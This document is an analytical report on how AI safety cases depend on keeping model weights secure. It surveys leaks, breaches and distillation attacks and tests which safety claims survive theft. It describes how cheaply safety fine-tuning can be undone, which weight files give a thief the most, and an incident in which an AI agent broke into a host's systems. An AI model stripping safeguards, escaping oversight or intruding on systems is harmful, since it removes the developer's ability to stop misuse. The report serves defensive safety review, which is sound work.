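# Weight security as a premise of AI safety arguments

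## Model weights, controlled deployment and safety cases

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. They are stored in very large files and, together with the code to run them, reproduce the model's abilities. Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI keep the weights of their strongest models to themselves and give customers remote access. When such a company argues that a model is safe, it often points out that it filters requests, watches for abuse and closes accounts. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without these safeguards. The safety argument therefore depends on weight security, meaning the measures that prevent unauthorised copying of the weights, even if this premise is unstated.

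### What a copy is worth

NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, describes an AI model's weights as the numerical parameters that determine its output for a given input, such as a user's question. These numbers encode nothing useful until the developer trains the model, which means running it on a very large number of examples and repeatedly adjusting the numbers to improve its outputs. For a language model, the examples contain trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A written description of the model does not contain the weights, so anyone who wants them must either repeat the training or copy the files.

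Training is the expensive way to obtain a model's weights. A study of weight security by RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that more than 100 experts helped produce, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

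Copying a model's weights costs only as much as the storage and a network connection. RAND assumed that the weights of a frontier model, one among the most capable of its time, take up terabytes, and a few terabytes fit on a portable drive. The size helps defenders a little, because a transfer that large is easier to notice or block than the theft of a password. According to RAND, someone with a copy then needs only computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which is how the weights fit together. The study estimated that the computing power would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, the money spent training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. Many engineers have to know the architecture, it is small enough to memorize, and a thief might work it out from the weights themselves.

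In a footnote, *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier AI, calls access to the weights "functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself". This is true for using or altering the current model, but it is a little too strong as a general claim, because a thief does not acquire the training data or the people who could build the next model.

A developer cannot recover model weights once someone has copied them. Copying leaves the original in place, and each copy can be copied again. NTIA explains that when a developer has published weights, a distribution site can delete its files, but people who have already downloaded them can still share them by other means. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party controls what circulates. Bengio and colleagues still judge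 takedowns a significant barrier to casual malicious users, and NTIA points out that large models tend to run in commercial data centres, where legal demands are more effective than on a private computer. Takedowns and legal demands are much less useful against a state with its own data centres.

### Served models and open-weight models

In a controlled deployment, the developer keeps the weights and decides who may use the model and how they access it. Users may be the developer's staff, a short list of vetted customers, or anyone who opens an account and sends requests through an app or a programming interface (API). An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. For safety purposes, the two differ in who can still intervene once people are using the model. The table draws on accounts of open release by NTIA and by Bengio and colleagues.

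| Control | Model served by its developer | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Filter requests and answers | The developer, for every user | Whoever runs the copy, if they want a filter |
| Monitor use | The developer | Whoever runs the copy; the developer sees nothing |
| Ban a user | The developer, by closing the account | Nobody, once the user has the files |
| Patch a flaw | The developer, for everyone at once | The developer can publish a new version, and each holder chooses whether to install it |
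| Switch the model off | The developer | Each holder, for that holder's own copy |

The developer's controls over a served model are far from perfect. Users still find jailbreaks, which are wordings that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. Bengio and colleagues report that these attacks have become less successful but still work fairly often. Serving the model gives the developer a chance to notice attacks and respond. Someone who holds the weights doesn't need a jailbreak, because they can run the model without the filters and retrain it until it stops refusing.

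A stolen model belongs in the right-hand column of the table, and in some ways it is worse than an ordinary open-weight model. A company that intends to publish weights can prepare by removing dangerous material from the training data and testing what the model can do after hostile retraining. OpenAI ran such tests on the open-weight models it released in August 2025 and reported that the retrained versions stayed below its threshold for high capability. A company that never meant to publish has less reason to take these precautions. Bengio and colleagues add that closed models are on average more capable than open ones, and that a thief faces none of the reputational, legal or commercial pressures that give a developer reason to be careful.

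### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, where companies had traditionally shown that a system was safe by showing that it followed the design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that following rules gave companies little reason to think through the safety of their own systems. A safety case requires the developer to persuade a reader who assumes at the start that the system is unsafe.

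A factory that wants to run a fast, heavy robot arm might claim that the arm will not injure anyone. Its argument is that the arm can hurt only people within its reach, that a fence keeps people out of reach, and that opening the gate in the fence cuts the power. Its evidence consists of drawings of the fence, repeated tests of the gate switch, and maintenance records. The setting is this arm behind this fence, with the switch working. Hardly any of the evidence concerns the arm itself, which could still break someone's ribs. If the factory moves the arm to an open floor, every test result remains true, but the case no longer shows that it is safe to stand near the arm.

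Buhl and colleagues count who can access an AI model, and how, among the key elements of its setting. In their sketch of a safety case, the system includes an API through which anyone with a free online account can use the model, and an AI assistant that monitors activity and flags suspected violations to a member of staff. They set the unacceptable level of risk at a yearly probability of one in ten million or more that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The figure is illustrative, but it applies to the whole system, so the conclusion is about the model together with its surroundings.

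Critics of safety cases say they give false assurance because a good one is so hard to write and to review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do. The method is nonetheless being taken up in AI. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. A safety framework is a company-wide policy on how to judge and contain the risks of the company's most advanced models. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all have one. These frameworks commonly call for a safety case, or at least an analysis of the remaining risk, once the developer has put its safeguards in place. Companies have been slower to publish these analyses of particular systems than to publish their policies. Anthropic, for example, publicly set out the argument for its own models in its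 2026 risk reports.

### How theft undoes the argument

The sketch by Buhl and colleagues rests on the claim that the model poses no unacceptable risk because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried. If that is true of the weights, and if the tests allowed for what a determined person could add by further training, it remains true if the weights are stolen. This argument has become harder for developers to make. Bengio and colleagues record that in 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. When tests cannot rule out such harm, the argument has to rest on the company's restrictions on use instead of the model's inability.

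A safety case that relies on controlled deployment concludes that the model is safe as the developer serves it. If the weights are stolen, others can run the model without the developer's controls, so the argument no longer shows that the model is safe.

A stolen model will not necessarily do harm. The thief may want it only for commercial reasons, or may lack the other things needed to cause a catastrophe. But a safety case that relies on controlled deployment doesn't establish whether the model is safe after a theft, because the thief can run it without those controls. Such a case therefore has to show that the weights will stay secure, or address what happens if they do not.

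### Thefts and leaks on the public record

Two sources appear to conflict on how often model weights have been stolen or leaked. Bengio and colleagues write that, as of December 2025, there were no confirmed, publicly documented instances of weight theft. More than a year earlier, RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and "arguably two".

Both answers can be right, because theft is copying by an unauthorised party, while a leak is release by someone who had legitimate access. The sources that RAND cites identify its cases as Meta's language model LLaMA and a model from Mistral. Meta had been giving LLaMA's weights to researchers who applied for them, and a copy soon appeared on public file-sharing networks in March 2023. Mistral's chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024 and blamed an employee of a customer with early access. No one needed to break in, since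 both companies had already given the weights to outsiders. The word "arguably" presumably refers to the Mistral model, which press reports described as close to GPT-4 in performance but not equal to it.

The distinction between a leak and a theft matters less in a safety case than it might in law, because both put a copy of the weights beyond the developer's control. A safety case that rules out hacking but does not address leaks by partners with legitimate copies omits the only way the weights of leading models are publicly known to have gotten out.

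The words "confirmed" and "publicly documented" in the 2026 statement leave room for thefts that the victim never noticed or didn't disclose. A spy service that obtained a frontier model would also have good reason to keep quiet. The same passage of the *International AI Safety Report* suggests that determined attackers could succeed. Intruders have got into other systems at leading AI companies, including Microsoft's email, and research suggests that AI data centres may not withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Some developers have committed to protecting weights against criminal syndicates and insiders (people with legitimate access), while others have made no public commitment. Bengio and colleagues expect that some improvements could come fairly quickly, but that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would probably take years. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research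 agenda, ranks defending weights against top-tier adversaries among the hardest problems in AI security.

Several incidents in 2026 resembled weight theft but involved other kinds of loss or misuse. In September, eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported a warning from three US agencies that six AI firms based in China had extracted capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale. Distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, can spread abilities that a developer wanted to contain, and a safety case may need to address it separately. But the imitator ends up with different weights, and the extraction passes through the developer's own service, where monitoring and bans still work. Outsiders also gained access to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected users,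 with the help of information from a breach at the recruitment company Mercor, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. This was a failure of access control. The outsiders used the model through the developer's service, so the developer can cut them off. An autonomous AI agent also broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for others. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) listed the losses as internal datasets and credentials.

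One newer case does involve weights. Fireworks AI, which runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers, suffered two breaches in October 2026. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reported that in the second, the attackers came in through a cloud provider that hosted the company's development machines and obtained billing records, datasets and "other AI-related data". 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, a Chinese report on the company's notice of 9 November, lists the unfinished model weights of a few customers among the data accessed. Seyfferth (2026), in *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen*, also names model weights. Access does not confirm that the weights were copied, and these were customers' partly trained models, not a leading developer's flagship. Still, the attackers were ordinary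 criminals who, by 杨's account, were after access tokens to resell, and they reached the weights through a supplier's supplier. A safety case that cites the clean record of December 2025 should give that date and mention Fireworks.

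## Finding where a safety argument depends on secure weights

The record of thefts and leaks matters to a safety case only if the case would fail once someone else had the weights. A reviewer can check this one claim at a time. Where a claim describes the model as "served by the developer", the reviewer replaces those words with "held by someone who can run and retrain it" and asks whether the claim is still true. Often the claim leaves those words out, and the reviewer has to add them first. For example, "The assistant will not help a novice make a pathogen" normally means the assistant as the developer serves it, with its filters switched on.

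If a claim is still true after the substitution, it is a weights-level claim, and theft does not affect it. If it becomes false, it belongs to a deployment-specific argument, which needs secure weights because it relies on how and to whom the developer serves the model. If nobody can tell, the reviewer should treat the claim as false, because the burden of proof is on the developer.

The test works best on the lowest claims in a case, those that rest directly on evidence. A broad claim such as "the model poses no unacceptable biological risk" usually combines several kinds of support, and only some of them may depend on the developer keeping the weights secure. The evidence needs the same test. For example, if testers spent a month looking for jailbreaks and found none, they learned something about the model with its filters but very little about the model without them.

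| Claim in the safety case | Still true for someone who holds the weights? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the dangerous ability, even after hostile retraining and with strong tools | Yes | The developer has already tried what a thief would try |
| The model lacks the dangerous ability as served | In part | The result stands for the unmodified model, but retraining or better tools may bring out more |
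| The model refuses harmful requests | No | The refusals come with the copy, and the holder can cheaply train them away |
| Filters block harmful requests and answers | No | The filters are separate software, which the holder can leave out |
| Monitoring catches misuse | No | The developer cannot see what happens on other people's machines |
| Only vetted users have access | No | The thief has access, and nobody vetted the thief |
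| Only the company's own staff use the model | In part | Outsiders can now misuse it, but arguments about harm from the company's own copies still stand |

A safeguard that fails the test is still useful, but only against people who reach the model through the developer.

### Claims that the model lacks an ability

Inability is the only common safety argument that, by definition, should still hold if the model's weights are stolen. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) describes it as the claim that a model is too weak to be dangerous even if the developer published it and removed every restriction. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) uses nearly the same definition, that the system cannot do the harmful thing "even absent any safeguards". Whether the evidence supports a claim this strong depends on what the developer tested.

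In the procedure Clymer and colleagues describe, testers first list the ways someone with unrestricted use of the model could cause the harm. They then design proxy tasks, such as answering questions about bioweapon development, that are safe to run and that any model able to carry out one of those plans could do. Next, the developer fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on demonstrations of the tasks and tests it again. If the model still fails, and if fine-tuning reliably brings out abilities of this kind, the failure is evidence that the weights lack the ability.

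A low score without the retraining step is much weaker evidence. The model may have refused, or the testers may have prompted it badly, and a thief with enough time can overcome both problems. OpenAI came closer to what a thief would do when it tested gpt-oss, its open-weight models of August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how the researchers removed the refusals and then trained the models further to make them as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. A developer that means to keep its weights should run the same kind of test before it relies on the model's inability to cause harm.

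Better tools are harder to allow for because some of them do not exist yet. Scaffolding, the software that people build around a model, lets it use other programs or work through a problem in steps, and new scaffolding has considerably raised the abilities of existing models. Clymer and colleagues expect that testers will not find the best scaffolding for a given task. They suggest that the developer either demonstrate a margin of safety, for instance by showing that the model fails even at much easier versions of the task, or follow progress in scaffolding and withdraw the model if it becomes dangerous. They point out that the second option works only if the weights are secure, since a developer cannot withdraw a copy that someone else holds. An inability argument that relies on later retesting therefore depends on weight security.

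One branch of the template by Goemans and colleagues has a similar dependency. For familiar kinds of cyberattack, the developer tests the model and argues that it can't give attackers much help. Nobody can write tests for kinds of attack that haven't been invented, so the developer promises to monitor for them, revise the safety case and respond. The first branch passes the substitution test, but the second fails in part because the developer could still watch for new attacks but could not see how a thief uses the model or take the copy offline. Goemans and colleagues say that a case for an openly released system may need more foresight for this reason. The same applies to a stolen model, which a thief could keep for years while the tools improve.

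The inability also has to be an inability to cause the harm itself. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, discuss the argument that a model is safe because it cannot scheme, or covertly pursue goals its developer did not intend. They note that a malicious person might fine-tune a model to carry out a harmful plan that it could never have devised, so a model that can't scheme may still be dangerous. Similarly, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that if dangerous knowledge is deleted from a model, users can put it back through prompts if the model learns well from what it reads there.

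### Refusals trained into the weights

Refusal training changes the weights, so a thief who steals the weights gets the refusals too, but removing them is cheap. In April 2026, researchers from Constellation, the Anthropic Fellows Program, Brown University and several other institutions released an evaluation of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* describes it as the strongest open-weight language model at the time, with abilities similar to those of GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 in areas that have both peaceful and harmful uses. According to another summary of the evaluation, *Automated draft from LLL*, one tester cut the model's refusals from 100% to 5% with less than $500 of computing and about ten hours of work, and the model kept its core abilities.

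OpenAI's result for gpt-oss was, if anything, more complete. After retraining, the models refused almost none of the unsafe requests and could keep their performance on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

Removing refusals also takes very little data. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by the UK AI Security Institute that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes are enough to remove a model's safeguards. In experiments for *RefusalGuard* (2026), training on ten harmful examples pushed the refusal rate of Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model, below 30% on three sets of adversarial requests. A larger model, Qwen-14B, lost its refusals in much the same way. The RefusalGuard fine-tuning method preserves refusals far better but somewhat reduces performance. It is useful to a company that fine-tunes models for customers, but a thief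 has no reason to use it.

Refusals can even weaken by accident. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) simulated a provider that fine-tunes models on customers' harmless data, mostly with 1,600 examples per model. In 84 of the 138 resulting models, the rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points.

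Most of these tests used open-weight models, but older results give little reason to think that a closed frontier model's refusals are more robust. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200, and others in which they removed a closed model's protections through the developer's own fine-tuning service. Gomes describes a similar attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo that used ten examples and cost less than $0.20. Researchers are still working on refusals that resist tampering, but Bengio and colleagues judged in early 2026 that robust versions were still hard to achieve.

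Removing a model's refusals does not by itself give it dangerous abilities, so a model that lacks useful knowledge of pathogens will still lack it. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) compared how often fine-tuned models complied with risky requests with how often their answers were harmful. Models generally complied more often than they gave harmful answers, because some of their answers were safe. Once someone else has the weights, a developer can't rely on refusals, and the safety argument has to rest on what the model is able to do.

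### Filters, monitoring and restricted access

The remaining claims in the table fail because the measures they describe are not in the weights. For example, Moonshot AI published the weights of a later model, Kimi K3, on 27 July 2026. Forkast, a news site, reported that people who ran the model themselves bypassed the safeguards on Moonshot's own service.

Monitoring has the same limit, even when it uses the model's own internal signals. The models in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones internally after their refusals had weakened. A provider could use that signal to block harmful requests, but someone running a stolen copy would have no reason to do so.

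If a company keeps a model internal, outsiders can't jailbreak it through a public service. The argument that outsiders won't misuse the model then depends more on weight security, because theft is one of the few ways left for them to use it. A safety case for internal use usually covers other dangers too, such as the model sabotaging the company's research. After a theft, the company's controls on its own copies still guard against that sabotage, but they don't limit what the stolen copy might do elsewhere.

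### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released a new model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both have the same weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's account of its tests and safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use and had extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted, and at release only vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending critical software, could use it.

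The extra safeguards were needed because the model is very good at breaking into software. Anthropic turned the safeguards off and tested Mythos 5 on flaws in Firefox 147, in a setup that lacked some of the browser's defences. It produced a full working exploit in 88.4% of 250 attempts, compared with 8.8% for the older Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's argument for releasing Fable 5 to everyone relied on classifiers, programs that separate permitted requests from forbidden ones. For cybersecurity, a first check examines the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which helps decide whether to block it. In most of Anthropic's products, a blocked request goes to Opus 4.8 instead. On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in exploiting known flaws, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after 27 turns on average. Anthropic concluded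 that Fable 5 gives its users no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does.

This argument doesn't work for Mythos 5, whose users need the abilities that the classifiers block. Its safety depends on who the users are. Anthropic chose a small number of partners with a defensive purpose and planned a similar vetted-access programme for biology.

Under the substitution test, the safety claims for both configurations become false. "Classifiers keep general users away from the model's strongest cyber abilities" fails because a thief can run the weights without the classifiers. "Only vetted partners can use the model without these safeguards" fails because the thief can use it too. A single theft is enough to defeat both claims, since someone who copied the weights behind Fable 5 would have Mythos 5 and could then train away any remaining refusals. A reviewer should therefore not count the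 two releases' safety arguments as independent protections against a thief. Better classifiers would strengthen the case that Fable 5 resists jailbreaks, but they would not make a stolen copy any safer.

Some of Anthropic's claims were about the model's abilities, and these depend less on secure weights. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 falls short of CB-2, its label for a model that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. Expert testing and trials of how much the model helped people used an earlier version without the usual safeguards against harmful requests. A thief would start by removing those safeguards, so these tests account for that step. Retraining the model specifically for biology, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, would be a harder test. Mythos 5 also seems to fall only slightly short of CB-2. Anthropic called the judgement much less clear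 than for previous models and thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced teams of experts working on new biological weapons.

Anthropic acknowledged that its argument depended on secure weights. It assumed the model could seriously help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and it listed security against weight theft among the protections against that danger. For new weapons, it wrote that a highly capable state making a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of reaching the model's unrestricted biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights, but that it did not believe such states were currently prioritizing this. Its conclusion that the risk was low therefore depended partly on foreign governments' priorities, which are harder to test than a classifier and could change without Anthropic noticing.

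### Where the dependency was first written down

The earliest clear statement of this dependence in the safety-case literature seems to be in a March 2024 paper by Clymer and colleagues. The paper reconstructs the reasoning behind Anthropic's 2023 commitment to take specific measures to secure a model's weights if the model could survive and copy itself on the internet. The reconstructed argument is that AI systems are probably safe if they cannot replicate on their own, or if their "weights are secured" and the developer monitors their actions on its servers well enough. Inability to replicate is sufficient by itself, but monitoring supports the argument only if the weights are also secure.

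The same paper lists secured weights as a prerequisite for two broader kinds of argument. Control arguments claim that the developer's restrictions prevent harm, but a thief can run the model without those restrictions. Trustworthiness arguments claim that the model would behave well even if it were able to cause harm. A stolen model would keep that good behaviour only until the thief retrained it, which is just as easy as retraining a model that refuses.

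Later in 2024, Balesni and colleagues devoted a section to the assumption. They wrote that control arguments assume the control measures are always in use, which stops being true if someone steals or publishes the weights. They extended the assumption to arguments that a model has no harmful goals. They also considered that someone might steal the key insights needed to reproduce the system, or tamper with the weights while the developer still holds them. The substitution test misses tampering, because the developer is still serving the model and every claim about filters and monitoring remains true. A reviewer has to check separately whether the model in service is the one the developer tested.

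The dependency is much harder to find in a later, more detailed example. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) presents a hypothetical developer's argument that refusals, classifiers, account bans and other measures keep the risk from an AI assistant below a set limit. None of the claims mentions weight security. The closest is the claim that the safeguards will stay in place as long as the developer offers the assistant. One of its two pieces of evidence is that nobody outside the developer seems "motivated and capable of removing safeguards". Read broadly, this includes people who steal the weights, but a reviewer could easily take it to mean hackers who switch off a filter.

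The example also includes a formula that shows how much depends on this claim. In the formula, a novice who uses the safeguarded assistant for time r/Q + E(r) has the same chance of success as one who uses an unrestricted assistant for time r/Q. Here r is the number of harmful requests that the novice gets answered, Q is the number the novice would make per day with an unrestricted assistant, and E(r) is the time spent evading safeguards. For someone who has the weights and has already removed the refusals, E(r) is zero, so the chance of success after any given time is the same as with an unrestricted assistant and the safeguards no longer reduce the risk.

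The hypothetical developer also promises to correct a dangerous deployment within a month, by restricting access if necessary. In a simulation of a jailbreak that defeats every safeguard, the risk takes three months to pass the limit, so a month is soon enough. After the weights leak, however, the developer can no longer control who has access to the model.

Theft may get so little attention in the example because the attacker is a novice with less than $30,000, who is unlikely to break into a leading AI company. But if someone else leaks the weights, the novice only has to download them, as people could with Meta's LLaMA in March 2023. Removing Kimi K2.5's refusals cost less than $500, well within the novice's budget. A case of this kind therefore has to rule out theft and leaks by anyone who might pass the weights on, even if novices are the only people expected to cause harm.

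## Listing which files and copies must be protected

A safety case that depends on secure weights has to include a list of the weights that must be protected. A developer usually has several files containing versions of a model, because it saves copies during training, makes variants for testing, shrinks some copies to cut running costs, and sends others to its partners' data centres. A thief needs only one of these and will probably look for the least protected one.

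A file or set of files belongs on the list if the relevant attacker, once holding it, could afford to use the dangerous ability outside the developer's control. The dangerous ability is the one the safety case addresses, so a case about biological weapons may produce a different list from a case about hacking. A password for the developer's service does not belong on the list, because the developer can cancel it. Cost matters because some files need further work before they are useful. A half-trained model that needs another $50 million of training is useless to a lone novice but may be good value for a government.

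A thief can use finished weights with very little further work. At RAND's estimate of half a cent per thousand tokens, a novice with $30,000 could generate about six billion tokens of output. The model's architecture doesn't need to be listed separately, because a careful safety case should assume that the thief already knows it.

### What each file gives a thief

Developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights partway through training, so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work. A late checkpoint can do nearly everything the finished model can. An early one may lack the dangerous ability, but the developer would have to test it to know. RAND warns that checkpoints can remain on a company's systems after training without anyone knowing.

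The copy of a language model saved before safety training deserves special attention because it has no refusals to remove. A model first learns from a huge body of text, and later training teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The earlier copy may be an awkward assistant, but further training can fix that inexpensively. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), describes later-stage training methods as typically inexpensive and able to improve a model's abilities significantly.

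Developers also remove refusals on purpose. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) explains that the company makes a variant with reduced refusals of each production model it tests, both to measure how dangerous the model would be if someone stole or jailbroke it and to produce training data for the filters. The Claude Opus 4.6 variant refused almost nothing, even when its instructions told it to refuse, though it occasionally still refused on a few subjects, including the handling of model weights. Stealing such a variant helps a skilled thief only a little, because stripping the refusals from ordinary weights takes little work, but it helps an unskilled thief more because the developer has already stripped them and checked the result.

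Compressed copies can be easier to steal than the original. Developers often store each weight with fewer bits (quantization) to make a model cheaper to run. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks a two-terabyte model to about 500 gigabytes, usually with some loss of ability. If a safety case relies on the weights being too large to copy unnoticed, it should use the size of the smallest copy that still has the dangerous ability.

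Adapters are small files that change how a model behaves when someone loads them together with its main weights. An adapter is useless without the main weights, but if those are open or already stolen, it may be the only file a thief still needs. An adapter trained on scarce laboratory data could be very valuable to a thief, though one that only removes refusals is not worth much.

A smaller model trained on a larger one's answers needs its own tests, because it may have learned the dangerous ability. If it has, it is a convenient target because it is quicker to copy and cheaper to run than the original.

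Large models do not fit on one chip, so developers split the weights into pieces called shards. A single shard can't be used to answer questions. RAND leaves open whether part of a model's weights would be useful to an attacker, and the experts it consulted disagreed widely about whether anyone could reconstruct the weights by querying a model. By querying several OpenAI models, researchers have recovered the matrices that convert tokens into numbers, but those are far from a working model. It seems safest to protect every shard as part of the full set, because a thief could collect shards over time, and one who had nearly all of them might be able to train replacements for the rest.

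The filters' weights don't contain the ability that the filters block, but a thief could practise jailbreaks on a private copy without the developer seeing, and then use the successful ones on the real service. A safety case that relies on filters should therefore include a separate claim that their weights are protected too. The filters' training data may also need protection. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company generates example requests and answers, including prohibited ones, to train its filters. If those answers are accurate, someone could learn from them without running any model.

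| File | What a thief gains | What is still missing | On the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished weights | The full ability, with refusals that are cheap to remove | Computing power | Yes |
| Late checkpoint | Nearly the full ability | Perhaps some final training | Yes |
| Early checkpoint | A head start on training | The rest of the training | Only if the attacker could afford to finish it |
| Model before safety training | The underlying ability, with no refusals | Training to follow instructions well | Yes |
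| Variant with reduced refusals | The full ability, ready to misuse | Computing power | Yes |
| Compressed copy | Most of the ability in a smaller file | Sometimes a little quality | Yes, unless tests show the ability is gone |
| Adapter | A change in behaviour or an added skill | The main weights | If it adds the ability to weights the attacker can get |
| Smaller model trained from the large one | Whatever abilities it picked up | Depends on the model | If it has the ability |
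| Single shard | Part of the weights | The other shards | As part of the full set |
| Filter weights | A private place to practise jailbreaks | The dangerous model itself | No, but under a separate claim |

### Anthropic's inventory as an example

In May 2025, Anthropic introduced ASL-3, its protection tier for models that could give serious help with its priority threats if fully accessible. The ASL-3 security standard focused narrowly on protecting the model's weights. Anthropic reasoned that a thief could use them to get the long series of harmful answers described in its threat model. Its wider security programme also covered customer data and other intellectual property.

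The February 2026 risk report includes a much fuller inventory, in eight categories, and few developers have published anything comparable. Three categories are the major commercial models of the time (Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5). The other five are older models, Claude Gov for national security customers, other fine-tuned models, models for internal use only, and small models for narrow jobs such as detecting misuse.

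Anthropic's division between protection tiers works much like the inclusion rule. Anthropic keeps models under ASL-2, its baseline tier, when it believes they would contribute little catastrophic risk "even if fully accessible" to an attacker. In one trial it used as evidence, people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Average scores were 25% for people with only the internet, 42% for those who also had Claude Sonnet 4 with its safeguards removed, and 63% for those who had Claude Opus 4. Sonnet 4 stayed under ASL-2. Opus 4 fell slightly short of the trial's threshold for ASL-3, which was 2.8 times the control group's score, but Anthropic gave it the stronger protection because it couldn't rule out that the model needed it. Listing a file when the evidence is unclear is sensible, because the developer can remove it from the list later but can't undo a theft.

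The inventory records where customers can use each model, how they use it, how capable it is and how well it behaved in tests. A safety case about theft would also need to cover how many copies exist, where Anthropic stores them and who can copy them, which the inventory doesn't record. The inventory was mainly a tool for judging whether models might sabotage the organisations that use them, and the number of backups hardly matters for that purpose.

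The report's full list of Claude models includes Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, but its table of protection tiers has no row for either. The catch-all row for older models covers only those less capable than Sonnet 4, which it puts under ASL-2. Anthropic says elsewhere in the report that models as capable as Opus 4 require ASL-3, so this is probably just an omission from the table. A reviewer should still look for such mismatches, because a model missing from a list may also be missing from the security team's checks.

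### Where the copies are

RAND considered five environments where a developer must protect weights: training, research on trained models, internal use, the public API, and installations that another organisation runs for itself. They may hold different versions of the same model.

The training cluster holds the checkpoints, the copy from before safety training, and the newest model, which hasn't been fully tested. The developer doesn't yet know whether the newest model has the dangerous ability, so the developer has to base the list on the abilities it expects the model to have. Research machines are likely to hold the variants with reduced refusals and anything else researchers have made from the finished model.

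Cloud partners add more locations. In February 2026, Anthropic offered its main commercial models through its own service, Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Microsoft's Azure. Service names do not show which data centres hold the weights, so a reviewer has to ask. Anthropic requires outside partners to have security controls equivalent to its own. OpenAI said in October 2023 that it distributed its unreleased weights only to Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. Even under that policy, weak security at either company could expose the weights.

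Government networks are harder to assess. Claude Gov runs on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where every user needs a security clearance and must work from an accredited network. These isolated networks may well be harder to steal from than a commercial data centre, but the model on them is more permissive than the public version. In Anthropic's tests, it cooperated significantly more often with requests that would normally count as misuse, sometimes beyond what Anthropic had intended. Anthropic also does not monitor how people use it. A safety case that includes this copy needs evidence from whoever runs the network, because the developer can see little itself.

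An outside evaluator who receives a copy of the weights adds another location to secure, even if the arrangement lasts only a week. An evaluator who works through an API holds only login details, and the developer keeps the weights. OpenAI said in a 2023 statement that it gave third parties access to its most capable models this way. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks both began with copies that the developer had given to outsiders.

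Backups and forgotten copies are easy to overlook because no one uses them. RAND lists several cases from outside AI. Attackers got into backups of Uber's user data kept in a less secure test environment, and an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs copied records of 17.5 million people to a laptop that was then stolen. In 2023, Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, including backups of employees' workstations, through an access token with overly broad permissions. A leak of that size could include the weights of several frontier models.

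Retired models stay on the list as long as a copy exists. Anthropic's full list had 19 entries in February 2026, going back to Claude 1. Taking a model off sale does not delete its weights or make them less dangerous, and a retired model may become more dangerous as people build better tools around it. A developer can shorten the list by deleting copies it no longer needs, which also saves money.

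### Internal variants that the safety case leaves out

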